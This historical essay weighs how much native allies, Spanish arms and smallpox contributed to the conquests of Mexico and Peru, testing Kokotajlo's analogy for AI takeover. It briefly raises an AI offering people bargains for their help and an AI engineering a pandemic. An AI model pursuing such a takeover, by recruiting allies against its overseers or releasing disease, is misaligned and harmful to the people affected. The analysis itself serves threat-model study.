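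How much of the invaders' success was due to what Kokotajlo calls "cunning" depends partly on who gave them information, and on whether capturing or installing a king made his subjects obey them. The historians' case would be much stronger if well-armed expeditions failed mainly where they found no allies. A further question is how a few officials and troops controlled very large populations after the battles. In those years the allies also found out what they got for their help, which should affect whether anyone would accept a similar bargain from an AI, if an AI could offer one.

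## Could Cortés or Pizarro have won without native allies?

The best evidence of what the invaders could do by themselves comes from periods when they had little local help. Both expeditions went through such periods, but Cortés's had more of them. He fought Tlaxcala for weeks before he allied with it. The Mexica later trapped him in Tenochtitlan when he had only a few thousand local fighters, and many of his allies went home for a while in the middle of the final siege.

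### Why Tlaxcala fought the Spaniards and then joined them

Hassig (2016), in *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*, puts the force that marched inland in August 1519 at about 300 Spaniards, forty or fifty Cempoalan warriors and 200 porters. The Cempoalans gave Tlaxcala a reason to distrust Cortés. As far as the Tlaxcalans knew, Hassig notes in *Xicotencatl*, his article on the Tlaxcalan general, Cempoala still paid tribute to the Mexica. Tlaxcala's rulers sent out about 3,000 men but put only a small party in the Spaniards' path. Hassig suspects that the rulers, who disagreed about the strangers, were testing whether the Spaniards meant to attack. The Spaniards chased the party and ran into an ambush.

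In the battles that followed, the Tlaxcalans far outnumbered the Spaniards, but only their front ranks could use their weapons, and Spanish guns and crossbows tore gaps in those ranks. The guns and crossbows fired only about a sixth as fast as Tlaxcalan weapons, so the Spaniards depended on accuracy. The Tlaxcalans tried to remove that advantage by attacking at night with 10,000 men, but Spanish horsemen broke up their formations, and the Tlaxcalans could not re-form in the dark.

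Even so, the Spaniards were losing to Tlaxcala. More than forty-five had died, leaving about 250, some of them unfit to fight. All ten remaining horses were wounded, food was running out, and the men were close to mutiny. Hassig thinks that attrition would soon have destroyed them if Tlaxcala had kept fighting.

Tlaxcala stopped fighting the Spaniards because it was also losing a much longer war against the Mexica. Armies in central Mexico used similar weapons and tactics, so neither side could easily break the other's line. An army that did could pour men into the gap and attack the enemy from the side. The Tlaxcalans saw that the Spaniards could open such gaps but were too few to exploit them, and Tlaxcala had plenty of men. In Hassig's view, the Tlaxcalans therefore proposed the alliance, although Cortés claimed it as his victory.

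Tlaxcala made its treaty with Cortés after weeks of fighting that it was winning. HistoryNet's account puts more weight on fear, with horses and gunpowder awing Xicotencatl the Elder, one of Tlaxcala's rulers, but awe would better explain a surrender in the first days. The treaty also fits poorly with Kokotajlo's model, in which a conqueror beats his rivals and then recruits them, because Cortés had not beaten Tlaxcala.

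Tlaxcala allied with the Spaniards partly because one faction there prevailed over another. Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces, each with its own king, and two of the provinces competed to lead it. Maxixcatl's province had the main market. Xicotencatl the Elder's province controlled the army, which his son, Xicotencatl the Younger, commanded because the father was old and blind. A quick victory over the Spaniards would have raised the son's standing, but the army failed to win one, which gave Maxixcatl a chance to prevail. The council of kings ordered the younger Xicotencatl to stop fighting, and he refused. He gave in only after Maxixcatl's troops and those of Huexotzinco, a neighbouring ally, left the field.

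Hassig also thinks that the Tlaxcalans prompted the massacre at Cholula a few weeks later. Cholula had been Tlaxcala's ally until a year or two before, when it went over to the Mexica. It was not on the road to Tenochtitlan, and he finds no evidence for the hidden Mexica army the Spaniards gave as their excuse. After the massacre, Cholula had a new ruler and was on Tlaxcala's side again, and the Tlaxcalans had learned that Cortés would kill for them. Hassig infers their role from who gained, and no witness confirms it. If he is right, the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés at least as much as he was using them.

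### The retreat of 1520

In June 1520 Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan from the coast with about 1,300 Spaniards, more than he had when he besieged the city a year later, and 2,000 warriors gathered in Tlaxcala. The Mexica let him in and then besieged him in his quarters. He tried repeatedly to break out, used up most of his gunpowder and nearly all his food, and fled at midnight. By Hassig's count, more than 860 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans died. Fewer than 500 Spaniards escaped, and they lost all their cannons and most of their other weapons.

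A Mexica army caught the survivors a few days later on the plain of Otumba. According to the Spanish accounts, Cortés and a few horsemen charged the enemy commander, killed him and took his standard, and his army broke up. Tlaxcalans fought there too, but only the Spaniards had horses. Otumba is therefore good evidence that the Spaniards could sometimes save themselves with very little equipment.

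The Spaniards still needed a refuge after fleeing Tenochtitlan. Fitch (2004), in *The Reconquest of Mexico*, describes an uncertain welcome at the edge of Tlaxcalan territory, where they complained of having to pay for food and water with the gold and jewels they had carried out of the city. Their reception improved when Tlaxcala's rulers came to meet them. Xicotencatl the Younger argued for ending the alliance, and doing so then was probably the best chance anyone in Mexico ever had to defeat Cortés.

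The rulers turned him down, but they increased their demands and now wanted lordship over Huexotzinco, Cholula and Tepeyacac, a nearby town under the Mexica. Cortés spent three weeks recovering in Tlaxcala, then attacked Tepeyacac on the first of August. If any single local decision made the Spanish victory possible, it was probably the rulers' refusal, which came when Cortés could not have forced anyone to do anything.

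### Who else joined, and what they supplied

The Cempoalans went home before Cortés first entered Tenochtitlan, according to HistoryNet, and a still small force of about 2,000 Tlaxcalan warriors, porters, guides and cooks went in with him. The great majority of the allies who fought in the siege joined in the first five months of 1521.

Texcoco, the second city of the Triple Alliance, was the most important of these allies. Ixtlilxochitl, who claimed its throne, had joined Cortés, and when they arrived with the Tlaxcalans, the reigning king, Coanacoch, fled to Tenochtitlan. Cortés gained troops, supplies and a safe base on the lake. Ixtlilxochitl needed Cortés too, because Coanacoch still had loyal soldiers in Tenochtitlan and might have retaken Texcoco. According to an essay on strategy by Noticonquista (2021), a history project at Mexico's national university, Texcoco's change of side reversed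 the balance of numbers. By April and May the Mexica were clearly outnumbered and had to fight mostly on the defensive.

During those months Cortés and his allies also campaigned around the lakes to cut Tenochtitlan off from help. They lost at Iztapalapa, Tlacopan and Xochimilco, three large towns close to the city, but won over many smaller ones. By the time the siege began, most of the altepetl of the Valley of Mexico were on the attackers' side, according to Navarrete's essay on the size of the war, *El tamaño de la guerra de 1521* (2021).

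Besides fighting, the native allies supplied labour, food and canoes. Navarrete estimates that 20,000 to 30,000 porters and helpers accompanied the army, along with thousands of women. He thinks much of the food must have come from Chalco and Xochimilco, the most fertile part of the valley. Farmers from Tlaxcala and Huexotzinco were away at the war, and he thinks the hunger that followed killed thousands. Allied peoples brought more than 3,000 canoes to one attack, by a modern estimate. When the Mexica cut gaps in the causeways that joined their island to the shore, local labourers filled them in so the attackers could cross. In the last weeks, thousands of local workers demolished the city house by house because the defenders kept using the buildings as cover.

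A separate essay on military history, Noticonquista (2021), adds timber, information and diplomatic contacts to this list. It concludes that without local troops the Spaniards would probably never have reached Tenochtitlan. That seems right for the march of 1519, when the Tlaxcalans lay in the way and could have killed them all.

### How small was the Spanish share of the army?

The table compares three estimates of the besieging army. Navarrete gives no figure for the Spaniards, so his rows use Kokotajlo's figure of about 1,000.

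| Estimate | Spaniards | People from the region | Spanish share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, low | About 1,000 | 80,000 | 1.2% |
| Kokotajlo, high | About 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.5% |
| Hassig, the three columns on land | About 600 | 60,000 to 75,000 | 0.8 to 1.0% |
| Navarrete, fighters only | About 1,000 | About 99,000 | 1.0% |
| Navarrete, with porters and helpers | About 1,000 | 119,000 to 129,000 | 0.8% |

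Hassig's columns leave out the men on the brigantines. A 2021 Noticonquista essay on the siege, following Bernal Díaz, puts their number at 300. Including them would raise the Spanish share to between 1.2 and 1.5 percent.

The figures for Spanish troops are fairly reliable because Cortés held musters, but nobody is known to have counted the allies. The historian López de Gómara reported that 60,000 Tlaxcalans came to the siege, but he relied on interviews with Cortés, an interested party, according to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*.

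The Tlaxcalans also had a reason to overstate the size of their army, because a larger one would have strengthened their request for an exemption from tribute. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* explains that they sent the crown a painted record of their alliance when they made that request. Navarrete calls his own figures uncertain.

These problems affect the local share of the army less than they affect the totals. Even if only 15,000 local people had fought, a fifth of Hassig's upper figure, they would still have made up about 94 percent of an army that included 1,000 Spaniards.

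The size of the Mexica army is even harder to estimate. Kokotajlo gives the defenders 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. Navarrete puts them at about 40,000, in a capital with 50,000 to 100,000 civilians. If Navarrete is even roughly right, the higher figures are impossible for the city alone, and the attackers outnumbered the defenders by more than two to one. That advantage would explain much of why Tenochtitlan fell.

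### What the Spaniards contributed in Mexico

Hassig gives the native allies far more credit than older historians did, but he still believes the Spaniards, who were 1 percent of the army, were necessary to its victory. He reports that even at the end, inside their own capital, Mexica troops were beating the allied contingents. To stop this, the Spaniards dressed gunmen in native clothing and hid them among the allied warriors. When the Mexica attacked what looked like an ordinary native force, gunfire broke their formation and the allies charged through the gap.

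The guns needed gunpowder, which came by sea, and few ships would risk the Gulf of Mexico in the hurricane season, from June to November. Hassig argues that Cortés delayed his march back to the Valley of Mexico until late December 1520 because he was waiting for ships, although the Tlaxcalans had probably been ready for weeks. By the time the siege began, his Spanish force had more than doubled and he had replaced his powder and weapons.

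Cortés received new supplies during the part of the war that he won, though Kokotajlo describes him as cut off from resupply. This complicates Kokotajlo's thought experiment about 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, because they would have run out of gunpowder, however cunning they were.

The supply was still barely enough. By the last weeks of the siege, powder was so short that Cortés approved building a catapult, on the word of a soldier who claimed to know how they worked. It threw its stones straight up, no higher than the machine itself. Hassig concludes that the war would almost certainly have turned against Cortés if the siege had lasted even a few more weeks.

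He is too confident here. The besiegers had cut off Tenochtitlan's fresh water, their boats were blocking its food supply, and smallpox had already killed many of its people. The Mexica might well have collapsed first.

The thirteen brigantines are often cited as a purely Spanish achievement. Each was about 42 feet long and carried twelve oarsmen, soldiers and a small cannon. Noticonquista's essay on the siege compares them with the Castilian fleet that helped take Seville, a river city, in the thirteenth century, so the Spaniards drew on experience that nobody in Mexico had.

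The Spaniards had no boats when they attacked Iztapalapa early in 1521. The Mexica broke the dikes to flood the town and then harried them from canoes as they retreated. During the siege, the attackers dug openings in the causeways so that the brigantines could pass through and protect them on both sides. The brigantines' crews also captured canoes carrying food and water into the city, and one crew captured Cuauhtémoc.

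Tlaxcalans cut and shaped the timber for Cortés's ships under the direction of a Spaniard named Martín López. Carriers took it over the mountains to Texcoco, where workers assembled the ships and dug a long canal to float them to the lake. The design, the cannons and the crews were Spanish, and nearly everything else was local. The Spaniards could not have built the fleet without Tlaxcala, and the Tlaxcalans probably would not have thought of building one on their own.

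Historians also disagree about who commanded the army. Hassig suggests that native leaders commanded whenever the forces were large, because Spaniards were such a small part of them. Noticonquista's strategy essay supports him a little, since it cites Díaz for the claim that leading Tlaxcalan nobles advised the change of strategy in late 1520. But the Spaniards' small numbers are weak evidence that they weren't in command, since generals are always a small share of an army. Other parts of Hassig's account suggest that the Spaniards had more control. He thinks Cortés persuaded the allies to keep fighting into the farming season, even though this hurt them badly, without telling them that his powder might run out.

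The death of Xicotencatl the Younger is another example. He brought an army to Texcoco in the spring of 1521, and Cortés hanged him soon afterwards. According to Díaz, he had deserted on the night he arrived. Hassig finds this hard to believe of a general who had just marched for three days, and Cortés's letters never mention it. In one article, Hassig suggests that Xicotencatl was simply going home for the planting, as armies usually did at that time of year. In the other, he argues that the charge was a pretext that suited both Cortés and Chichimecateuctli, the rival who took over the Tlaxcalan army. Both explanations can be true. Cortés was able to have an ally's general killed because other Tlaxcalans were glad to see him go.

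### Who joined Pizarro

In Peru the allies joined over a longer period, and fewer documents describe what they did. The best records come from the Huanca, who lived around Jauja in the central highlands, on the road from Cajamarca to Cuzco. They had been on the losing side of the Inca civil war, and their lords began sending Pizarro food and people in 1533.

In the 1550s and 1560s those lords petitioned the Spanish court in Lima for a reward, listing what they had supplied over the years. The lists came from khipus, the knotted cords on which Andean officials kept accounts. The Peruvian historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano published the petitions in the early 1970s and argued that rivalries among Andean lords had done more than the Spaniards to destroy the Inca Empire. The khipu accounts are more exact than a witness's memory of events forty years earlier, but the lords were still using them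 to seek a reward from the king.

The Cañari came from the south of what is now Ecuador, and Atahualpa had killed a great many during the civil war. Some joined the Spaniards fighting his remaining generals in the north, and others served in Cuzco. The Chachapoya, from the cloud forests north-east of Cajamarca, had rebelled against the Incas several times. The Incas had settled people from both groups around Cuzco, and some of them later helped defend the city against an Inca army.

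None of Pizarro's native allies gave him an army of tens of thousands, as Tlaxcala gave Cortés. He won his first victory, at Cajamarca, before any of them had joined him. They mattered most in 1536, when Manco Inca rebelled.

### The sieges of Cuzco and Lima

Hoffman's figure of 190 Spaniards inside Cuzco is reasonable, but it doesn't include their Andean allies. Restall estimates that the defenders had fewer than 1,000 of these allies at the start of the siege and more than 4,000 later, or about twenty for each Spaniard. Two of Manco's brothers and other Inca nobles were among those who joined the Spanish side. Restall thinks Manco would probably have wiped out Pizarro's forces if the Spaniards hadn't had these allies.

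Manco's men set fire to the thatched roofs of the city and took Sacsayhuamán, the fortress on the hill above it. Spanish horsemen broke out and attacked the fortress from behind, and after several days they and local fighters retook it. Later, many of Manco's soldiers went home to plant their fields, much as armies in Mexico did. The siege ended in 1537, as Diego de Almagro's expedition returned from Chile.

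Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui, who had destroyed the relief columns in the mountains, attacked Lima in August 1536. Lima stands on flat ground near the sea. Spanish cavalry charged his army as it entered the city and killed him, and his men withdrew. The Spaniards also had local help. Later accounts credit Contarhuacho, a ruler in the highlands of Huaylas whose daughter had a child with Pizarro, with sending people to relieve the city. PBS, in its publicity for a documentary about the rebellion, called the native fighters "Indian mercenaries", a poor description of people whose ruler sent them to protect her daughter's household.

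By contrast, the military historian John Guilmartin argued that Spanish tactical superiority decided the war in Peru. In his account, steel weapons, horses and the discipline to fight as a unit let small groups of Spaniards defeat much larger Inca armies on open ground. Inca clubs and slings could hurt an armoured man but seldom killed him.

The events of 1536 fit fairly well with the idea that Spanish horsemen were strongest on open ground. The Incas destroyed whole Spanish columns in narrow valleys, where horses could not charge and men on the slopes could roll boulders onto them, but they lost on the plain at Lima. On the march to Cuzco in 1533, the Spaniards won several battles and lost few men. Their worst moment came at Vilcaconga, where Inca troops caught a group of tired horsemen on a steep hillside.

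Guilmartin's case explains Spanish victories in battle better than it explains Spanish control of a mostly mountainous country. Even a garrison on a plain needed food carried through the passes. The Incas were also learning to counter the Spaniards by digging pits for the horses and fighting on slopes, so tactical superiority probably mattered most in the first year or two.

### The skeletons from Puruchuco

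Archaeologists have found skeletons near Lima of people who may have died in this war. Murphy, Gaither and colleagues (2010), in *Violence and weapon‐related trauma at Puruchuco‐Huaquerones, Peru*, examined 258 skeletons of people over fifteen, from two cemeteries dating from roughly 1470 to 1540. They found injuries from around the time of death on 48, or 18.6 percent. The rate was 25 percent in one cemetery, 57AS03, and 13 percent in the other, Huaquerones. Several injuries at 57AS03 match those caused by firearms and sixteenth-century European weapons.

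European weapons caused only a small part of the damage. Pringle (2010), in *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?*, quotes the finding that most of the skull injuries probably came from native weapons such as maces and clubs, and only a few from Spanish ones. NOVA's *The Producer's Story*, a page by the makers of the PBS documentary, reports that of 70 people in the Puruchuco cemetery, three (about 4 percent) showed clear signs that Spanish weapons had killed them.

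This seems to strongly support the view that Andean people did most of the fighting, and Pringle reads it that way, but other explanations are possible. Current World Archaeology's *Incas under fire* reports that the team considered whether Spaniards had used native clubs. Murphy thought it more likely that the invasion had set off fighting among Andean communities. The cemeteries were also in use for about sixty years before Pizarro came, so some of the violence may have had nothing to do with him.

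Bones are also an incomplete record, because a lance or sword can kill without marking the skeleton. The team was surprised to find no sword cuts, because documents describe swords as the standard Spanish weapon.

Hassig's account of Mexico suggests another reason for caution about the skeletons. If Spaniards broke an enemy formation and their allies then killed the scattered men, nearly all the wounds would come from native weapons, even if the Spaniards had made the victory possible. The skeletons are good evidence that many of the killers used Andean weapons, but they don't show whether those killers would have won without the Spaniards.

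### If the allies had been hostile, absent or neutral

"Without native allies" could mean several things. The peoples who helped the Spaniards might have fought them instead. They might have been absent from the war and given no help at all. Or they might have stayed neutral but let the Spaniards pass and sold them food.

The best evidence on the effect of local hostility comes from Mexico, where Cortés's later ally Tlaxcala was hostile for about three weeks in September 1519. He lost around 15 percent of his Spaniards and had no way to replace them quickly. If Tlaxcala had stayed hostile, he might have got back to the coast, where he had left about 150 men, and waited for more ships, but he could hardly have gone on to Tenochtitlan. It's hard to see how the expedition could have survived an attack by Tlaxcala in July 1520, when Cortés had fewer than 500 exhausted men and no cannons.

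The Spaniards in Peru came close to having to fight without native allies in 1536, when much of the southern and central highlands joined Manco. They held Cuzco and Lima with help from the Cañari, Chachapoya and others. If those peoples had also fought for Manco, the garrison of Cuzco would very probably have died, as Restall thinks. But that wouldn't have ended the Spanish presence in Peru. Pizarro had ships and a port, and the help he had requested from other Spanish colonies was beginning to arrive, so the Andeans could have destroyed one force and still been unable to stop the next.

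It is harder to judge how Cortés would have done without allies, but two events in Mexico come fairly close to a test. In June 1520 he had 1,300 Spaniards and a few thousand Tlaxcalans in Tenochtitlan, and he lost disastrously. The following year he had about 1,000 Spaniards and perhaps 100,000 native allies, and he won. The comparison isn't clean, because by then smallpox had struck, he had the brigantines, and he was attacking the city from outside instead of being trapped inside it. Still, it is very hard to believe that the number of Spanish soldiers decided the outcome.

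The second event came during the siege. On June 30, 1521, the Mexica captured 68 Spaniards in a single battle on one of the causeways, and many of the allies left. Hassig notes that nobody punished them. The Spaniards held on in their camps with the brigantines' help and resumed the advance after most of the allies had come back. Restall similarly thinks Spanish weapons could keep the invaders alive until Spanish or native reinforcements came, but could not win the war.

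Peru has no comparable episode. Pizarro's men captured Atahualpa without local help, so they could win one battle against an enemy who did not expect it. After that they always had some Andean people with them. Any estimate of how far they would have got alone depends on how much weight one gives Guilmartin's argument. The battles on the road to Cuzco suggest that the Spaniards might have reached the city alone, but they could hardly have held it through the siege of 1536.

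It is hardest to tell from the evidence what would have happened if the native allies had stayed neutral. A neutral Tlaxcala might still have let Cortés through in 1519, and Moctezuma, who admitted the Spaniards without a fight, might still have received him. After the retreat of 1520, a neutral Tlaxcala might have gone on selling the Spaniards food for gold, as its border towns did at first. But Cortés would have had no timber or carriers for his ships and no Tlaxcalan army.

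But Tlaxcala was only one of many altepetl with a grievance. If it had refused to help Cortés, Ixtlilxochitl would still have wanted the throne of Texcoco, and Chalco or Huexotzinco might have provided some of the same help. A refusal by one people would have mattered much less than a refusal by all of them, and the events in Mexico don't show what would have happened if all had refused.

The same is true of Peru, although Pizarro began with less local help and could draw on more Spaniards over time. If the Huanca had stayed neutral, he would have marched more slowly and been less well fed. If the native people inside Cuzco had stayed neutral in 1536, the danger would have been far greater, because 190 Spaniards would have had to watch the walls, guard the food and retake Sacsayhuamán without the thousands of people who did most of that work.

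## What epidemics contributed

Smallpox may have helped the Spaniards win their wars, and later epidemics may have helped them hold the territory. These claims need different evidence. An epidemic that killed Tlaxcalans as readily as Mexica would not necessarily have changed who won the siege of Tenochtitlan. But if epidemics kept killing people for the rest of the century, there might have been too few left to drive the Spaniards out.

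### Smallpox in Mexico, 1520

Smallpox broke out in the mines of Hispaniola in December 1518. By the following May it had killed a third of the island's remaining native people, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas*. It spread to Cuba, and Narváez's expedition carried it from there to the Mexican mainland in April or May 1520. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa 1994) traces its slow spread inland to Tlaxcala and then, in September or October, to Tenochtitlan, where it lasted about sixty days.

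Nahua elders who had lived through the war later described the epidemic to Bernardino de Sahagún, a Franciscan friar. People covered in pustules cried out when they tried to move, and many starved because nobody was well enough to look after them.

In Spain nearly everyone caught smallpox as a child, so most of the conquistadors were immune. In Mexico adults and children fell ill together. McCaa thinks the resulting lack of nursing made the disease far deadlier, and he cites an 1898–99 epidemic among the Hopi, in the American Southwest, as evidence. Of 421 patients who accepted care, 24 (6 percent) died. In a settlement half the size that refused care, 163 people (74 percent) died. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large.

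Historians disagree about how many people died in 1520. Francis Brooks argued in 1993 that Mexico had suffered only "a mild attack of smallpox, such as occurred in contemporary Europe". He thought later writers had taken their stories of mass death from Motolinía, a friar who compared Mexico's troubles with the ten plagues of Egypt. If he was right, those stories all rest on one friar's religious argument.

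McCaa at first had some sympathy for this view but lost it as he checked the sources. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a Spanish judge who sailed with Narváez, reported in August 1520 that smallpox had done great harm on the mainland. He wrote about twenty years before Motolinía, though he had left in May and saw only the beginning of the epidemic. Several Nahuatl annals, which recorded each year's main events, also list smallpox for 1520, and one of them does not mention the Spanish invasion. Motolinía himself wrote that half the people died in some provinces and a little less in others. An editor, probably working in Spain, changed this to more than half in most provinces.

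McCaa agrees with Brooks that half is too high an estimate of the death rate for Mexico as a whole. He puts it between a tenth and a half, perhaps about 30 percent. Nobody counted the dead, so this is an informed guess, but his case against a mild epidemic is convincing.

### Did smallpox decide the siege?

The smallpox epidemic in Tenochtitlan was over by about December 1520, and the siege began at the end of May 1521. The siege lasted eleven weeks and nearly exhausted Cortés's gunpowder. Most deaths in the city that summer were probably from hunger, thirst and fighting. A popular account, which Barnett quoted against Kokotajlo, instead has Cortés easily defeating an army in ruins and finding the streets full of smallpox victims.

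Smallpox did more damage through the people it killed before the siege. The most important of them was Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's brother and successor, who had led the attack that drove the Spaniards out. Brooks thought that he died in August or September and that no source gave the cause. McCaa cites the Annals of Tenochtitlan, in which Cuitláhuac dies of the pustules in late November or early December, after a reign of eighty days. Peter Martyr, a chronicler in Spain, had also named smallpox as the cause by 1526.

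A new Mexica ruler normally began by raiding subject towns to make them acknowledge him. Cuitláhuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had about a month before Cortés returned to the Valley of Mexico and began winning those towns over one at a time. This is the best reason to think smallpox affected the outcome.

The epidemic also killed leaders on the Spaniards' side. Maxixcatl, the Tlaxcalan ruler who had argued for standing by the Spaniards after their retreat, died of it later that year. If he had died before the debate, Xicotencatl the Younger might have won it. Some of the lords of Chalco died too. Cortés told the king that many native lords were dying and that their people wanted him to choose the successors. He was defending his right to appoint rulers, so he had reason to exaggerate the people's enthusiasm, but the deaths did give him vacancies to fill.

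If the epidemic killed the same share of people on both sides, it did little to change the odds in the siege. Adding back 30 percent losses to both armies would not change Navarrete's ratio of attackers to defenders.

One conquistador, Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, thought smallpox had shortened the war by killing many warriors and captains whom the Spaniards would otherwise have fought. He wrote this in a petition for a reward, where most men emphasized their own deeds, so the admission carries some weight. But Motolinía wrote that smallpox mainly killed children and the poor, and that the lords died in the siege. Smallpox probably made the Spanish victory quicker and more likely, but the evidence is not good enough to show that it decided the war.

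### Did smallpox reach Peru before Pizarro?

Huayna Capac, the Inca emperor, died around 1527 while campaigning in the north, and his eldest son, Ninan Cuyochi, died soon afterwards. Their deaths led to the war between Huáscar and Atahualpa that Pizarro encountered. In the usual account, smallpox killed both men after spreading overland from Spanish settlements farther north, faster than the Spaniards advanced.

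*Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions this account. No one in the Andes in the 1520s left a written report like the judge's from Mexico, and the chroniclers who wrote later disagree about what killed the emperor. Most of the respected ones say smallpox, according to the InterAmerican Institute, but others say measles or sores, and Garcilaso de la Vega describes chills and fevers that began after the emperor bathed in a lake. The Andean writer Guaman Poma, quoted in *Ao germe o que é do germe* (Martínez Castilla, 2020), says the emperor died of measles and smallpox inside a rock where he had hidden from other people. Some versions are plainly legends. In one from 1613, retold in PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, a messenger in dark clothes brings a box of butterfly-like things whose escape foretells disaster.

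The InterAmerican Institute favours bartonellosis, a bacterial disease that sand flies carry. It causes fever and a severe rash, was unknown to the Spaniards, and has broken out in armies on the march.

McCaa and colleagues also quote a 1565 description of Titu Cusi, a son of Manco Inca, as a man of about forty with smallpox marks on his face. Smallpox had therefore reached the royal family by then, but he could have caught it as a small child or in the epidemic that struck Peru in the late 1550s.

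Geneticists have now found DNA from the smallpox virus in the Andes. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* describes a 2026 study in *Science* of bone from thirteen people buried at Camarones 9, an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile. A woman in her early thirties and a man of 18 to 20 had DNA from a smallpox strain that had split from a European branch around 1296. Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* calls this the first molecular confirmation that colonists brought the disease. But the two people died between 1492 and 1631, according to Archaeology's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came From Europe* (2026), so they could have died long after Pizarro. They also lived far from where Huayna Capac fell ill.

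The diagnosis matters because smallpox would probably have killed a large part of the emperor's people as well, leaving Pizarro a much weaker country to invade. If the disease was bartonellosis, the empire may have lost a ruler and an heir but few others, and Pizarro was lucky in his timing. Barnett quoted an estimate that smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Incas within a few years. The top of that range is hard to believe, because the Incas fought a civil war with large armies and then raised another for Manco in 1536.

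### The later collapse

Epidemics in 1545 and 1576 probably killed a larger share of Mexico's population than the one in 1520. Sahagún claimed to have buried 10,000 people in Tlatelolco alone during the 1545 epidemic. But the population was larger in 1520, so that epidemic may still have killed the most people, as the Tlaxcalan historian Diego Muñoz Camargo thought.

Nobody is sure what the disease of 1545 was. The Nahuas called it cocoliztli, or pestilence. Virginia Tech's *Cocoliztli* suggests a haemorrhagic fever, which causes severe bleeding, but calls the exact diagnosis unknown. In the John Locke Foundation's *New research suggests colonization might not have been the reason*, the epidemiologist Rodolfo Acuña-Soto says the symptoms don't fit smallpox and suspects a disease carried by native rats. The best physical evidence so far is from 2018, when Åshild Vågene and colleagues reported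 DNA from *Salmonella enterica*, a bacterium that can cause a typhoid-like fever, in the teeth of people buried in Oaxaca during the epidemic. But their method could not detect RNA viruses, which include many that cause haemorrhagic fever, so a second disease may have been present.

Estimates of Mexico's population before the conquest run from 4.5 million to 30 million, but McCaa finds that nearly all researchers agree it fell by more than half by the end of the sixteenth century. He thinks the fall probably exceeded 75 percent overall and 90 percent in parts of the tropical lowlands. He blames forced labour, slavery, heavy tribute and damage to the land as well as disease. In Peru, the archaeologist R. Alan Covey told CIDRAP, the population fell by about 50 percent in roughly thirty years, based on census data from the 1570s. He thinks hunger and forced labour helped the epidemics to spread.

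This collapse probably did more to make the conquests last than smallpox had done to win them. It also reduced the allies' power. Texcoco, which had joined Cortés, went from about 15,000 citizens to fewer than 600 by the 1580s, according to the local historian Juan Bautista Pomar, and was then too small to threaten to change sides. But the collapse cannot explain how the Spaniards held central Mexico for the 24 years before the epidemic of 1545. The Spaniards also depended on native labour, and in 1576 Sahagún feared that the native people would die out and leave the land to wild animals, because there were too few Spaniards to settle it.

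### The argument over Kokotajlo's post

Barnett disagreed with Kokotajlo, arguing that disease had been the main cause of the conquests in the Americas and that weapons and strategy had mattered little. If so, he said, people who worry about AI should study whether it could engineer a pandemic, since a machine would not catch the disease. Kokotajlo agreed that this was worth studying but defended his conclusion.

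He replied that Cortés had got most of the way to victory without smallpox. After reading Prescott, he wrote that Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months before the disease arrived. He thought the chance of a Spanish victory without it might have been over 50 percent.

Cortés had less control over the Mexica empire than "ruled" suggests. He held Moctezuma prisoner and gave him orders, but Mexica officials still ran the empire, and few Spaniards could speak to them. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spaniards left native governments mostly in place for years after 1521. The claim that Moctezuma had submitted came from Cortés, who could then present the uprising of 1520 as a rebellion against the Spanish king. Holding the emperor did not protect Cortés when Tenochtitlan rose against him.

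Cempoala and Tlaxcala joined Cortés before anyone in Mexico had smallpox, so disease can't explain why they did. But the Mexica also drove him out of their capital before smallpox reached it. The events before the epidemic therefore show that he could find allies and get into the city, but not that he could hold it.

Kokotajlo's other main reply was that even if disease had destroyed 90 percent of the empires' strength, a tiny force would still have beaten one about a thousand times its size, instead of ten thousand times. In Mexico, a population of 3 to 6 million is 6,000 to 12,000 people for each of Cortés's original 500 soldiers. Taking away 90 percent leaves 600 to 1,200. McCaa's middle figure for 1520 leaves 4,200 to 8,400, which supports Kokotajlo's point more strongly than his own 90 percent assumption does.

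Barnett answered that a state that loses 90 percent of its people loses far more than 90 percent of its power, because its chain of command breaks down. That is plausible, and the death of Cuitláhuac is a small example. But the epidemic of 1520 killed far less than 90 percent of the population. Kokotajlo added that the Black Death had killed a comparable share of Europeans without letting bands of adventurers take over their kingdoms, though he admitted that he had not checked this. The comparison is also weak, since no outsiders immune to plague arrived in Europe looking for allies.

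The bigger problem with the arithmetic is that it leaves out the native allies, so the ratio of Spaniards to Mexicans explains little, whether or not it accounts for smallpox.

Kokotajlo also correctly pointed out that no epidemic helped Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean, which shows that Europeans could win against heavy odds without one. But Albuquerque's ships could supply and defend the ports he took, and he left the large inland states alone.

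In some places disease worked against the invaders. Malaria and yellow fever killed so many Europeans in tropical Africa that they seldom sent armies far inland before quinine, a malaria drug, came into wide use in the nineteenth century. In the Caribbean, where smallpox had helped to destroy the native population, yellow fever later ruined a French army in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Kokotajlo thinks the African case supports his argument, because without disease as an explanation, the Europeans' failure there would be evidence against the importance of skill and weapons. But the case supports him only if disease was the main obstacle, and African armies also stopped Europeans.

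Bengal is a better counterexample to Barnett's argument than Albuquerque's conquests are. Indians had lived with smallpox for centuries, and newcomers from Britain died of unfamiliar fevers, but the East India Company still conquered the province.

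## How the East India Company built an Indian army

Fevers killed many newcomers from Britain, so the Company had a practical reason to hire soldiers who had grown up in India. Indian recruits were also easy to find and cost much less than Europeans, as Herring notes in the journal *Essays in History*. The Company hired a few as early as 1686, but it didn't give them European weapons or drill, and they mostly guarded its forts and warehouses.

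In the 1740s Britain and France went to war, and their trading companies fought each other on India's south-east coast. The French were quicker to train Indian infantry, known as sepoys. In 1746 a few hundred French soldiers and French-trained sepoys beat the much larger army of the nawab of the Carnatic, the local ruler, outside Madras. The British in the region soon began training their own sepoys.

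### From hired guards to drilled battalions

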